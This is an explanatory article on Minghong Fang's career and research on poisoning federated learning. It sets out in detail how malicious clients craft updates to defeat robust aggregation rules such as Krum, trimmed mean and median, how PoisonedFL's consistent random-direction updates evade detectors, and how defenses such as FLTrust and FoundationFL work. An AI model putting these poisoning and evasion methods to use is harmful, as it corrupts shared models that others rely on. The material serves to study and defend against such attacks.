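# Minghong Fang: career and research in AI security

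## Who is Minghong Fang, and where did Fang train and work?

Minghong Fang is a tenure-track assistant professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Louisville, in Kentucky. Fang studies how attackers can corrupt machine-learning systems during training and how to defend against such attacks. Most of this work concerns federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Fang came to Louisville in the fall of 2024, according to the department's newsletter, *CSE Bytes* (2025). Before that, Fang was a doctoral student at Iowa State University and The Ohio State University, and a postdoctoral researcher at Duke University for two years.

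*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of federated training into three steps. First, a server sends the current model to the participants, or clients, which might be phones, or hospitals that want a joint healthcare model but will not share patient records. Each client then adjusts the model to its own data and sends back the result. Clients usually make this adjustment by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Finally, the server combines the results from all m clients into a new shared model, w = A(w₁, …, wₘ), where A is the aggregation rule. The simplest rule is a plain average. A client can send either its whole adjusted model or only the change, known as a model update, and the two are equivalent for the rules in that paper.

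Poisoning means corrupting this process from the inside. In data poisoning, the attacker plants bad examples in the training data and lets the learning run as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls some of the clients and sends the server manipulated updates. A plain average has no protection against this. Suppose nine out of ten clients are honest and report the value 1 for some parameter. An attacker who controls the tenth can bring the average to −5 by reporting −59. If the server took the median instead, it would still get 1. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules are designed to give a usable result even when some clients send arbitrary or malicious updates.

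### From Iowa State to Louisville

Fang began doctoral work in September 2017 in Jia (Kevin) Liu's group in Iowa State's computer science department. Liu had arrived only the month before and stayed until August 2020, according to The Ohio State University's faculty profile, *Liu, Jia (Kevin)*. Fang was therefore one of the group's first students there. The group worked mainly on the theory of machine learning and on optimization for networks (how to divide limited capacity among many users or machines), rather than on security. Liu lists Fang's research interests on the group's website as the security of recommender systems, the security of crowd-sensing systems (which pool readings from many people's devices) and resource-efficient blockchains. The list does not include federated learning, the subject of most of Fang's later papers.

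In August 2020 Liu moved to Ohio State's department of electrical and computer engineering, and Fang moved too. Fang had spent about three years at Iowa State and had less than two years of the doctorate left. Fang received the PhD from Ohio State in 2022, according to *Graduate/Emeritus Faculty*, the University of Louisville's official list of its graduate faculty. The biography in *Computer Science and Engineering Department Faculty Candidate*, Louisville's notice for a seminar Fang was to give as an applicant, also lists the PhD as from Ohio State, in the department of electrical and computer engineering.

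The month of Fang's PhD is less certain than the university and year. Liu dates both the PhD and the end of Fang's time in the group to May 2022, while an online profile of Fang gives August 2022. The Ohio State University (2022) held a summer commencement on August 7 of that year, so Fang might have finished in May and received the degree in August, but this is a guess.

From 2022 to 2024 Fang was a postdoctoral associate at Duke, in the group of Neil Zhenqiang Gong, who works on the security of machine learning. The Louisville seminar, "Toward Secure Federated Learning", dates from this period. The University of Louisville announced that the talk would first cover how malicious clients can corrupt the shared model with crafted updates, then methods that stay secure against "a bounded number" of such clients. No one offers a defense that works however many clients the attacker controls.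 In the 2019 paper, Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, since with more it would be easy to manipulate the model.

The move between universities also explains why Fang's best-known paper appears with two different affiliations. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020) presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference on computer security, in August 2020, the month Liu changed universities. The conference's page lists Fang at Iowa State, but the preprint, which has the same title and the same four authors, gives an affiliation and email address at Ohio State. Fang did the research at Iowa State, and the preprint first appeared in 2019, while Fang was still there. Authors can replace a preprint with a newer version, so the Ohio State address must come from a later revision.

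### Two mentors

Liu was Fang's doctoral advisor and counts Fang among the group's PhD graduates. However, Liu did not co-author the 2020 paper. Gong is the last author, and Fang and colleagues state in a footnote that Fang did the research under Gong's supervision.

Gong was also at Iowa State when Fang arrived, as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering with a courtesy appointment in Fang's department. On an old Iowa State webpage, Gong lists Fang under "Other Students I mentored", separately from the group's own PhD students. The same list includes Tianchen Zhou, who also did a PhD with Liu. Gong must have started mentoring Fang before leaving for Duke in 2019, the year in which the appointments in Duke University's *Neil Gong* begin. They worked together again at Duke, where Gong's *Current Group Members* page, which also covers past members, lists Fang as a postdoc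 from 2022 to 2024. Gong adds there that the two had already worked closely together during Fang's PhD.

Liu supervised Fang's doctorate, while Gong supervised the project that established Fang's reputation and later employed Fang as a postdoc. Fang's security research did not come from Liu's group, despite the degree. Fang was also not one of Gong's doctoral students, though the most-cited paper may give that impression.

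### Coauthors

Many of Fang's coauthors come from one or other of these groups.

| Coauthor | Connection | Work with Fang |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaoyu Cao | Gong's PhD student, first at Iowa State, then at Duke | The 2020 USENIX Security paper |
| Jinyuan Jia | Gong's student at Iowa State, then at Duke | The 2020 USENIX Security paper |
| Yueqi Xie | Among the other PhD students and interns in Gong's Duke group | A defense against model poisoning (ICML 2024) and an attack (CVPR 2025) |
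| Yuqi Jia | Coauthor with Gong | Two papers on federated learning (NeurIPS 2025) |
| Haibo Yang | Liu's PhD student, 2018 to 2023 | Papers on federated training (ICLR 2021, ICML 2024) |
| Peiwen Qiu | Liu's PhD student from 2021 | The ICML 2024 paper with Yang |
| Prashant Khanduri | Postdoc with Liu, 2020 to 2022 | The ICML 2024 paper with Yang |

Cao was Fang's closest collaborator on the early work. They contributed equally to the 2020 paper, and Cao's 2022 Duke dissertation is titled "Secure Federated Learning: Attacks and Defenses", which also describes much of Fang's work. Cao later took a research job at Meta, and Jinyuan Jia became an assistant professor at Pennsylvania State University. In Liu's group, Fang also overlapped with Zhuqing Liu, who arrived in 2019 and now teaches at the University of North Texas, and for most of a year with Zifan Zhang, a master's student who left for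 a PhD at North Carolina State University.

ML Anthology, which indexes machine-learning conferences and their workshops, lists nine papers by Fang from 2021 to 2025. Gong coauthored five of them, Liu coauthored two, and neither coauthored the other two. Both papers with Liu are about how well federated training works when some clients are missing, and neither title mentions an attacker. The 2021 paper concerns "linear speedup", the hope that training gets faster in proportion to the number of clients doing the work, in the realistic case where only some clients take part in each round and their data differ in kind. All five papers with Gong are about attacks or protection: three on poisoning and how to detect it or trace its source, one on attacks in which a participant seeks an advantage over the others, and one on protecting the intellectual property in a model.

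Liu may have taught Fang security as well as optimization. Liu's summary of Fang's interests is mostly about security, and Yang, from the same group, lists robust and secure optimization as a research interest. But the large majority of the federated security papers in the index come from Fang's partnership with Gong, which has continued since Fang left Duke.

Fang is not the first author of any of the nine papers. In this field the first author usually did most of the work, so Fang was most likely a supporting researcher or co-supervisor on these papers, which is normal for a postdoc or a new professor who works with students. The index understates how often Fang has been lead author, because it leaves out security conferences, including the one where the 2020 paper appeared with Fang's name first.

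Two of the papers have neither mentor as a coauthor. The first author of one is Ming Yin, who was an undergraduate in Gong's group before starting a PhD at Duke. That paper deals with backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker can trigger later, in models made by merging other models. Fang wrote the other paper, on privacy attacks in federated learning, with Wenjin Mo, Zhiyuan Li and Mingwei Fang, none of whom appears among the members of either mentor's group. It came out in 2025, after the move to Louisville, and may be an early sign that Fang's network of collaborators no longer depends on the two mentors.

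### Awards and a citation ranking

Liu records two awards from Fang's student years. In 2020, Fang received the Research Excellence Award from Iowa State's computer science department, which reflects Fang's standing within the department but does not allow comparison with students elsewhere. Fang also received a student scholarship for the 2021 Web Conference, a large conference on web research. Conferences usually give such scholarships to help students attend, not as prizes for papers.

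The 2020 paper's citation ranking is better evidence of influence outside Fang's own institutions. It ranks 40th in *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers*, with 1,146 Google Scholar citations as of September 2024, nearly nineteen times the average for 2020 papers in the comparison.

The seminar biography says the paper was "selected" for this list, but the list was compiled from citation counts, not by a jury. Konrad Rieck explains in *Influential Security Papers* (2025) that a program collected the counts for papers from the four top security conferences and a second tier of others, then sorted them. Rieck published one list by raw count, which favors older papers because they have had longer to gather citations, and another, which includes Fang's paper, that corrects for age.

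A weakness of the correction is that it can rank a recent paper highly on very few citations. The next entry, number 41, is a 2024 paper on web privacy with 15 citations, which put it far ahead of its year because the average 2024 paper had hardly any citations yet. Fang's paper has more than a thousand citations, so its high place doesn't depend on this effect, but its exact rank means little. That rank was also bound to change. By the summer of 2025, a paper on jailbreaking (tricking chatbots into breaking their rules) had gone straight to the top of the age-corrected list. Rieck closed the service in September 2025, after Google began to block automated collection from Google Scholar.

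The ranking also calls for caution because it compares security papers with one another, and those about machine learning can draw citations from a second, very large field. Several of the highest-ranked papers are about private training or attacks on neural networks. The many researchers who cited the paper may have built on the attack, tried to defend against it, or mentioned it in passing. Rieck warns that citations are only one measure of how the field received a piece of work.

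### What "safety" means in this work

Fang works in AI safety and security, studying how to limit the damage a dishonest person can do by contributing to a system that would otherwise work properly. Many writers use "AI safety" to mean a different problem, whether a highly capable system will pursue goals that its makers did not intend. In the seminar notice, the University of Louisville listed Fang's interests as machine learning, security and privacy, with a recent focus on where they meet, along with optimization for learning and networking.

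In the 2020 paper, the attacker wants the trained model to make mistakes on all sorts of inputs, until it is useless to the people who paid for it. Fang and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack and give the example of a company that sabotages a competitor's system. Other poisoning attacks aim to cause errors only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Safety against either kind of attack means that a model can still be trusted after strangers have helped train it.

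Research in the other sense also goes on in Fang's department. The issue of the University of Louisville newsletter that reported Fang's CVPR paper also introduced a book by Roman Yampolskiy, a tenured professor in the department, and Soenke Ziesche. The book's subjects include the welfare of AI systems, the neglect of consciousness in alignment research, and whether AI might found religions. Fang's papers are on very different subjects. Fang has made no known public statement on the long-term risks of AI or on how governments should regulate it. The closest is a remark in the seminar abstract that privacy rules such as the European Union's GDPR have helped make federated learning attractive. That remark is there only to explain why so many people want to use a method that an attacker can poison.

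## What did the doctoral research show?

Fang's first security papers dealt with fake accounts. Recommender systems learn what to suggest from users' ratings, so anyone who can register accounts can influence the suggestions. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), Fang, Gong and colleagues worked out which items each fake user should rate to get one chosen product recommended to as many people as possible. They tested the attack on Amazon video ratings, with one fake user for every hundred real ones. The share of people who saw an unpopular item among their ten recommendations rose from 0.01% to 5.76%. Much of that increase was due to the small number of ratings in the dataset, since older, cruder attacks already reached about 3%.

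In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) attacked matrix factorization, a common method that predicts ratings from a few hidden traits of users and items. They based the fake ratings on the real users who most affected predictions for the item they wanted to promote. On Yelp data, adding 0.5% fake users got a random item recommended to 150 times more people.

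Crowdsourcing has a similar weakness. A company asks several workers to judge each item and combines their answers, often giving more weight to workers who usually agree with the rest. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack in which fake workers answer like real workers on items where they have little chance of shifting the result. This gives them a high weight, which they use to shift the results on the other items. In one test, 38 people had scored the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100. Adding four fake workers, about 10% of the total, raised the mean squared error on the targeted texts to 93.69, which means the typical shift was about 9.7 points.

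Fang's mentors, Gong and Liu, coauthored all three papers. In each paper, the attacker adds a few participants and solves an optimization problem to decide what they should submit. Fang applied the same approach to federated learning, where participants submit model updates instead of ratings.

### The four aggregation rules

The 2020 USENIX Security paper tested four Byzantine-robust aggregation rules. Two handle each model parameter separately. The median rule takes the middle of the clients' values for a parameter. Trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. It must drop at least as many values at each end as there are malicious clients.

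Krum compares whole updates. For each client's update, the server adds up the squared distances to its nearest neighbors, then uses only the update with the smallest total as the new shared update. The idea is that an attacker's update can't do much harm if it is selected, because it resembles many other updates.

However, an update can contain one extreme parameter and still look normal overall. Bulyan addresses this by running Krum repeatedly to pick a set of updates and then, for each parameter, averaging the values closest to the median. In tests with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Bulyan picked 60 updates and averaged 20 values per parameter. Bulyan is slow because it runs Krum many times and Krum compares every pair of updates, so Fang and colleagues concentrated on the other three rules.

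These rules came with mathematical guarantees. For trimmed mean and median, theorists had proved that the error shrinks at the best possible rate as the data grow, at least for problems with a simple bowl-shaped error surface. Fang and colleagues did not dispute the proofs, but pointed out that such guarantees ignore constant factors. An error a hundred times larger can satisfy the same guarantee, so an attacker could still substantially increase the error of a rule that is optimal in theory.

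### How the attack works

The attacker can take over genuine clients or add fake ones, and can make them send the server anything. Fang and colleagues considered attackers with full and partial knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacker sees every client's data and update, which is unrealistic in federated learning but gives an upper bound on the damage. With partial knowledge, the attacker sees only what is on the clients under its control. In most experiments the attacker also knew the aggregation rule. The server had an advantage too, since it knew how many clients were malicious and set its rule accordingly.

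In each round, the attacker tries to push the shared model against the direction it would otherwise have taken. Let w be the model that the server would have computed without an attack, and w′ the model it computes with one. Let s be a list with one entry per parameter, +1 if the parameter would have risen in this round and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker chooses the malicious updates to

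maximize sᵀ(w − w′).

The attacker makes a parameter's value in w′ as low as possible if the parameter would have risen, and as high as possible if it would have fallen.

An example with a single parameter shows how this gets past trimmed mean. Five honest clients send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. Two malicious clients each send 0.7. The server drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the remaining 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives 0.9. The result is too low because the server dropped the two highest honest values along with the two malicious ones. Sending −100 instead would gain the attackers nothing, because the server would drop that too, and 0.7 is harder to spot.

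Trimmed mean therefore limits the damage in this round to 0.1, but the attackers can repeat the attack every round. If the honest updates stayed the same for ten rounds, the parameter would rise by 9 instead of 10.

That only slows learning, but the attack does more harm when the honest clients' values are further apart. Suppose they send −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, which again average 1. Two malicious values just below −3 leave the server with −3, −1 and 1, whose average of −1 moves the parameter in the wrong direction. In the experiments, too, the attacks on trimmed mean and median did more harm when the clients' data were less alike.

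The consistent direction is essential to the attack. Fang and colleagues tried a version that pushed the model as far as possible each round without regard to direction. When they tested it against trimmed mean, using a simple classifier on handwritten digits, the error rate was 10%, no worse than without an attack. The directed version raised the error rate to 52%.

Krum requires a different attack, because the attacker has to get one malicious update chosen. The attacker crafts an update that moves every parameter the wrong way by the same step, λ, and has the other malicious clients send near copies of it. Krum tries to exclude malicious updates by picking the one closest to its nearest neighbors. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, it counts 78 neighbors for each update. Nineteen of those can be the copies, so the crafted update has to be close to only 59 honest ones. The attacker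 starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum picks the crafted update.

An attacker with partial knowledge has to guess the right direction for each parameter from the updates its own clients would have sent if they were honest. In one test against trimmed mean, the attacker guessed correctly for 72% of the parameters with 50 clients in the system, and for 76% with 100.

### What the experiments found

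In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 20 of the 100 clients. The table gives the percentage of test examples that a neural network got wrong before and after an attack with partial knowledge.

| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11 → 75 | 6 → 14 | 6 → 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16 → 90 | 10 → 26 | 9 → 21 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue from colorectal cancer patients) | 29 → 73 | 17 → 69 | 17 → 57 |
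| Breast Cancer Wisconsin (cell measurements) | 3 → 17 | 2 → 14 | 3 → 17 |

Fashion-MNIST has ten classes, so random guessing would give an error rate of 90%. Krum did worst on the three image datasets, probably because it relies on a single client's update in each round. Full knowledge increased the error surprisingly little in most cases. On MNIST, the attack with full knowledge raised the error to 77% for Krum, 23% for trimmed mean and 32% for median. Fang and colleagues tested Bulyan only briefly, on MNIST with a simple classifier, using the updates they had crafted for Krum. Bulyan's error rate rose from 14% to 36% when the attacker had partial knowledge.

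Cruder attacks did much less damage. Sending random updates or flipping the labels in the malicious clients' training data had little effect in most cases, although label flipping did raise the error on the tissue images for Krum and trimmed mean. The researchers also ran the best data poisoning method of the time for ten days on a graphics processor to produce 240 poisoned examples. Spread over the malicious clients, these raised the error by only one or two percentage points under the three robust rules. These results support the paper's argument that manipulated updates are a more serious threat than manipulated data.

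The attack had limits. It was effective only when the attacker controlled more than about 10% to 15% of the clients, a share that Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, later called unrealistic for genuine clients in systems with millions of users. It also depended heavily on knowing the server's aggregation rule, so a server that kept its rule secret would have been considerably safer. Updates crafted for Krum raised the error of trimmed mean only from 12% to 15% and that of median from 13% to 18%, while updates crafted for trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. Fang and colleagues described some of these results as good transfer, but the increases are small compared with the 70% error that the Krum attack caused against Krum itself.

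### Two defenses that fell short

Fang and colleagues adapted two existing defenses against data poisoning. Both adapted defenses require the server to hold a small validation dataset (100 examples in this work). For each client, the server computes the shared model with and without that client's contribution and checks both on the validation data. It then removes the clients whose contributions do the most harm. Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) measures harm by the number of mistakes. Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) measures it by the loss, which also reflects how confident the model is in each answer.

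LFR reduced the error under the attack on trimmed mean from 23% to 12%, the same as with no attack. ERR only reduced it to 21%. When the server used median against the same attack, ERR raised the error from 19% to 25%. With 100 examples, an error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, so ERR probably missed the small effect of a single client.

Krum's error stayed high under both defenses. The attack had raised it from 14% to 72%. ERR reduced it to 62%, LFR to 58%, and removing every client that either method flagged reduced it to 48%. This is likely because the malicious updates were nearly identical. If the server leaves one out, Krum can pick another, so no single client appears to do much harm. The defenses also sometimes removed honest updates, and they slightly raised the error of trimmed mean and median against the updates crafted for Krum.

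### The attack as a test for later work

Other researchers soon used the attack as a baseline for their own. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr presented stronger attacks in *Manipulating the Byzantine* at the NDSS security symposium in February 2021. They compared attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, in which the attacker could not see the honest clients' updates. The Fang attack, as they called it, reduced accuracy by 11.8%, and an earlier attack called LIE ("a little is enough") reduced it by 30.0%. Their own attack reduced it by 45.6% when the attacker knew the aggregation rule and by 44.5% otherwise.

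They gave several reasons for the gap. The Fang attack's solution for Krum was far from optimal, and the attack used a rule of thumb against trimmed mean and median. It worked well when data were divided among clients as in the 2020 paper, but poorly when all clients had similar data or when the data were highly unbalanced. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also found that it had no noticeable effect when the attacker didn't know the rule, a worse result than in the paper's own transfer tests. If better attacks exist, the four rules are more vulnerable than the 2020 paper showed.

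By 2026 the attack was one of many. *EnCAgg* (2026), which proposes a defense against poisoning that changes over time, cites the 2020 paper alongside several newer attacks. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on Byzantine-robust systems in which the malicious clients do not collude, whereas Fang's attackers share what they know and send matching updates. These papers show that researchers were still working on the problem, but not that the 2020 attack was still a standard test. After 2021, beating only the Fang attack would have been weak evidence that a defense worked.

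### FLTrust

Fang's own defense against the attack appeared at the same symposium in 2021. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argued that the older rules had failed because the server had no client it could rely on and could only look for outliers among the clients. FLTrust gives the server a small, clean dataset, by default 100 examples, which its staff could collect and label by hand. In each round, the server computes an update from this dataset, as a client would, and uses it as a reference.

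The server first compares the direction of each client's update, gᵢ, with that of its own update, g₀. It measures this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Negative values become zero, and the result is the client's trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

Next, the server rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so that nobody gains influence by sending huge numbers. Finally, it takes an average weighted by the trust scores:

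g = (1 / Σⱼ TSⱼ) · Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). One client sends (2, 0), which points the same way, so it scores 1 and is scaled down to (1, 0). Another sends (3, 4), which scores 0.6 and is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). An attacker sends (−50, 0), which scores zero and is excluded. The average, weighted by score, is (0.85, 0.3). The attacker can influence it only by sending an update that points at least partly in the server's direction.

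The 2020 defenses also used a small dataset at the server, but only to decide which clients to remove. FLTrust can reduce a client's influence without removing the client, and it doesn't require knowing how many clients are malicious. Because it doesn't rely on a majority, it can also work when most clients are malicious.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious by default. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed-mean attack from the 2020 paper raised the error of trimmed mean from 24% to 72%, median from 25% to 75%, and FLTrust from 18% to 20%. A plain average had an error of 16% without an attack. Across all six datasets, attacks meant to ruin the whole model never pushed FLTrust's error more than four percentage points above that of a plain average without an attack. An attack that planted a hidden trigger succeeded against FLTrust at most 3% of the time.

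They also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust by putting its formula into the 2020 attack framework. FLTrust withstood this attack when 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. This is a fairer test than reusing old attacks, but the same people designed both the defense and the attack, and they acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist.

FLTrust's accuracy still depended heavily on the clients' updates. On a version of MNIST in which clients held different mixes of digits, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Changing the formula also raised the error rate. When the researchers let negative scores count, it rose to 28% even with no attack. When they included the server's own update in the average with full weight, the attack designed for FLTrust raised it to 94%.

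FLTrust also includes a proof that the learned model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped error surface, which neural networks lack, and a trusted dataset drawn from the same source as the clients' data. The bound loosens as the model gains parameters and tightens only as the trusted dataset grows. It is therefore weak for a large network with 100 trusted examples, and the experiments are much better evidence that the method works.

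FLTrust's weak point is its trusted dataset, which must be free of poison and resemble the clients' data. To test the second requirement, the researchers increased the share of the trusted data that came from a single class. On the same version of MNIST, FLTrust held up well when that share was 40%, with an error of at most 8% under any attack. At 80%, the error was only 11% with no attack, but 90% under the attack designed for FLTrust. On CIFAR-10, the same imbalance ruined the model even without an attack.

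The MNIST result is the more worrying of the two, because a company could run such a system for months without noticing anything wrong. The trusted dataset is also hard to check in advance, since the server in federated learning does not see the clients' data. A company building a digit recognizer can easily collect balanced examples, but a group of hospitals with very different patients would find it much harder.

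## What has Fang worked on since, at Duke and Louisville?

In the main experiments with the 2020 attack, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that nobody could control a similar share of clients in a large deployed system. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word. The leading attacks of the time assumed control of up to 25% of clients, which would mean up to 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations.

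An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a huge network of hijacked devices, or exploit a popular app to hijack its users' phones. Engineers would then have to keep the malicious code compatible with the app while evading malware scanners. Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out that anyone with this much access could make money more directly, through stolen passwords or bank fraud. An insider at the app's company might reach a large share of clients, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

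They estimate the realistic limit at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into the device. They base these estimates on surveys of deployed systems and discussions with experts.

At those levels, even a plain average did better than earlier papers had suggested. On CIFAR-10, model poisoning reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%, and data poisoning to 85.1%. On Purchase, a set of shopping records, model poisoning reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%, a large drop given that only one client in 10,000 was malicious. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of ten percentage points in its introduction but about two in its main analysis.

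The evidence for robust rules is stronger. With trimmed mean, Multi-Krum (which averages several updates picked by Krum) or norm bounding, no attack at realistic levels lowered accuracy by more than about one point. Norm bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a set length and then averages the updates, so it takes hardly more computation than averaging alone.

Much of this robustness arises because the server in a large system picks only a few clients for each round. If one client in 10,000 is malicious and the server picks 50, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200, and honest clients can repair the damage in between.

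However, Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the company already blocks fake accounts. They argued that if an attacker could run millions of them, the company should fix its account checks before deploying federated learning.

### PoisonedFL

Fang's next major attack was PoisonedFL, which Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) described in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* and presented at the CVPR conference in 2025. They agreed that attackers can't afford to take over many genuine clients, so the attacker in PoisonedFL only registers fake ones, for example by simulating Android phones on a laptop. The attacker sees the shared model, because the server sends it to every selected client, but doesn't see any genuine client's data or updates and doesn't know the aggregation rule.

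Xie and colleagues first looked at why earlier attacks did so little damage against robust rules. They ran the 2020 attack against trimmed mean on MNIST and measured how many parameters in the malicious updates reversed direction from one round to the next. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% did, and the model's error was high. Later the share rose above 40%, and the model recovered. The 2020 attack takes its direction from the honest updates, which probably point in less consistent directions once the model is nearly trained. MPAF, Cao and Gong's attack with fake clients, reversed more than 35% of parameters throughout.

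These reversals matter because a robust rule limits the attacker to a small effect in each round. If the attacker can still shift a parameter by 0.1 per round, 1,000 rounds in the same direction move it by 100, but if the direction is random each round, the shifts mostly cancel and typically move it by only about 3.

In PoisonedFL, the attacker therefore chooses a direction once and keeps it. The direction is a random list s, with +1 or −1 for each parameter. It doesn't need to be a particularly harmful one, since a model that moves far enough in a random direction ends up close to guessing. In round t, every fake client sends

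gᵗ = λᵗ · vᵗ ⊙ s,

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, vᵗ sets the relative size of each entry and λᵗ sets the overall size.

The sizes have to look plausible, or the server will filter the updates out. To choose vᵗ, the attacker takes the last change in the shared model and subtracts a rescaled copy of the last malicious update, which leaves a rough estimate of what the genuine clients sent. The attacker sets λᵗ to a multiple of the length of the last change, and that multiple starts at eight.

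The attacker then checks whether the attack is working from how the model's parameters have moved over the past 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out the malicious updates, about half the parameters would have moved in the chosen direction by chance. If the share that did so isn't clearly above half, the attacker cuts the multiple by 30%, though never below 0.5.

By default, Xie and colleagues used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was fake. The server picked 10% of clients per round by default. They tested eight defenses on five datasets and compared PoisonedFL with seven other attacks. To give the 2020 attack an advantage, they let it use every genuine client's update. The table shows the percentage of MNIST digits the model got wrong under six of the defenses. Random guessing would get 90% wrong.

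| Defense | No attack | 2020 attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 6 | 11 | 89 |
| Median | 5 | 8 | 9 | 86 |
| Norm bounding | 2 | 5 | 31 | 90 |
| Multi-Krum | 2 | 6 | 3 | 75 |
| FLTrust | 3 | 4 | 3 | 89 |
| FLAME | 3 | 3 | 3 | 89 |

Norm bounding, which *Back to the Drawing Board* had recommended as sufficient and light on computation, failed completely against PoisonedFL, as did FLTrust, which Fang had helped design. Another of the eight defenses, FLDetector, flags clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, so the consistency of PoisonedFL's updates helped it avoid detection.

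Across all five datasets, PoisonedFL did more damage than every earlier attack in 32 of 40 combinations of dataset and defense. In six others, PoisonedFL and an earlier attack both reduced the model to close to random guessing. The 2020 attack was stronger against trimmed mean on Purchase, causing an error of 70% compared with PoisonedFL's 54%, but only with its unrealistic access to every genuine update. PoisonedFL's weakest result was against FLAME on Purchase, where it raised the error from 12% to 28%.

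Xie and colleagues also tried to stop their own attack. One detector flagged clients whose updates hardly ever changed direction. It worked until the attacker randomly reversed about 8% of the signs in each round. The detector then caught no fake clients, and the attack still ruined the model. A second detector flagged near-identical updates, but the attacker evaded it by adding noise. Limiting how far the model could move over the whole of training reduced the error, but not enough, because the model still moved in a random direction.

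PoisonedFL answers only part of the realism objection. It shows that an attacker can do great damage without breaking into anyone's phone or seeing anyone's data. In another test, Xie and colleagues ran the 2020 attack using data reconstructed from the shared model instead of real updates. It did no damage against the median defense on MNIST, so the objection to the older attack was right on this point.

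PoisonedFL still needs many fake clients. On CIFAR-10, adding fake clients equal to 5% of the genuine ones was enough to break every defense except Multi-Krum and FLAME. That was 60 accounts in the test system, but it would be 50 million at Gboard's scale. The smallest share tested was 1%, a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for model poisoning. Changing how many clients the server picked per round made almost no difference, but one client in six was fake in that test, so most rounds included an attacker. The result therefore doesn't refute the argument that attackers in a large system would rarely take part.

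The threat is most plausible for a small or medium-sized service that anyone can join and that checks accounts poorly. It is much weaker for a group of hospitals or banks that know one another, as Xie and colleagues acknowledged. For a service as large as Gboard, the threat depends on how well the company can detect fake devices, which neither paper measured.

### Two ways to defend the server

Xie, Fang and Gong also proposed a defense, FedREDefense, at the ICML conference in 2024. The server checks whether real training could have produced each update by trying to construct a small artificial dataset that would lead to the same update. This works approximately for genuine updates but poorly for handcrafted ones, so the server excludes clients whose updates it can't reconstruct. Because the defense checks each client separately, it doesn't need a trusted dataset or a majority of honest clients.

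PoisonedFL's updates follow a random pattern and don't come from training on data, so they should be hard to reconstruct. But FedREDefense was not among the eight defenses in the PoisonedFL experiments, and an attacker might adapt to it too. An attacker who trained on mislabeled data would be harder to catch by reconstruction, because those updates do come from training.

At the NDSS security symposium in 2025, Fang took a different approach, as first author and without either mentor. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argued that trimmed mean and median are good enough if the server first makes the set of updates more uniform. Their method, FoundationFL, works as follows:

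1. For each parameter, the server finds the largest and smallest values that any client sent. This gives two extreme updates, gₘₐₓ and gₘᵢₙ.
2. It scores each client's update by its distance to the nearer extreme: sᵢ = min(‖gᵢ − gₘₐₓ‖, ‖gᵢ − gₘᵢₙ‖).
3. It picks the update with the highest score, which is the one farthest from both extremes.
4. It adds copies of that update, by default half as many as there are clients, and applies trimmed mean or median to the whole set.

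(One sentence in the paper describes a high score as a sign of malice, but the formulas and the algorithm treat it as a sign of safety.)

In the earlier example, honest clients send −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, which average 1, and two malicious clients send values just below −3. Median and trimmed mean both give −1. The server then adds three copies of 1, the value farthest from both extremes. Median now gives 1, which removes the error caused by the attack, and trimmed mean gives 0, which halves it.

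Fang and colleagues tested FoundationFL on six datasets against 12 attacks, with 20% of clients malicious by default. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 attack raised the error of trimmed mean to 79% and of median to 84%. With FoundationFL, the errors were 25% and 24%, close to the 22% of a plain average without an attack. On MNIST, FoundationFL reduced the error of trimmed mean under the same attack from 27% to 5%. When the server instead added random updates with the same average and spread as the clients' updates, the error on MNIST was 91%.

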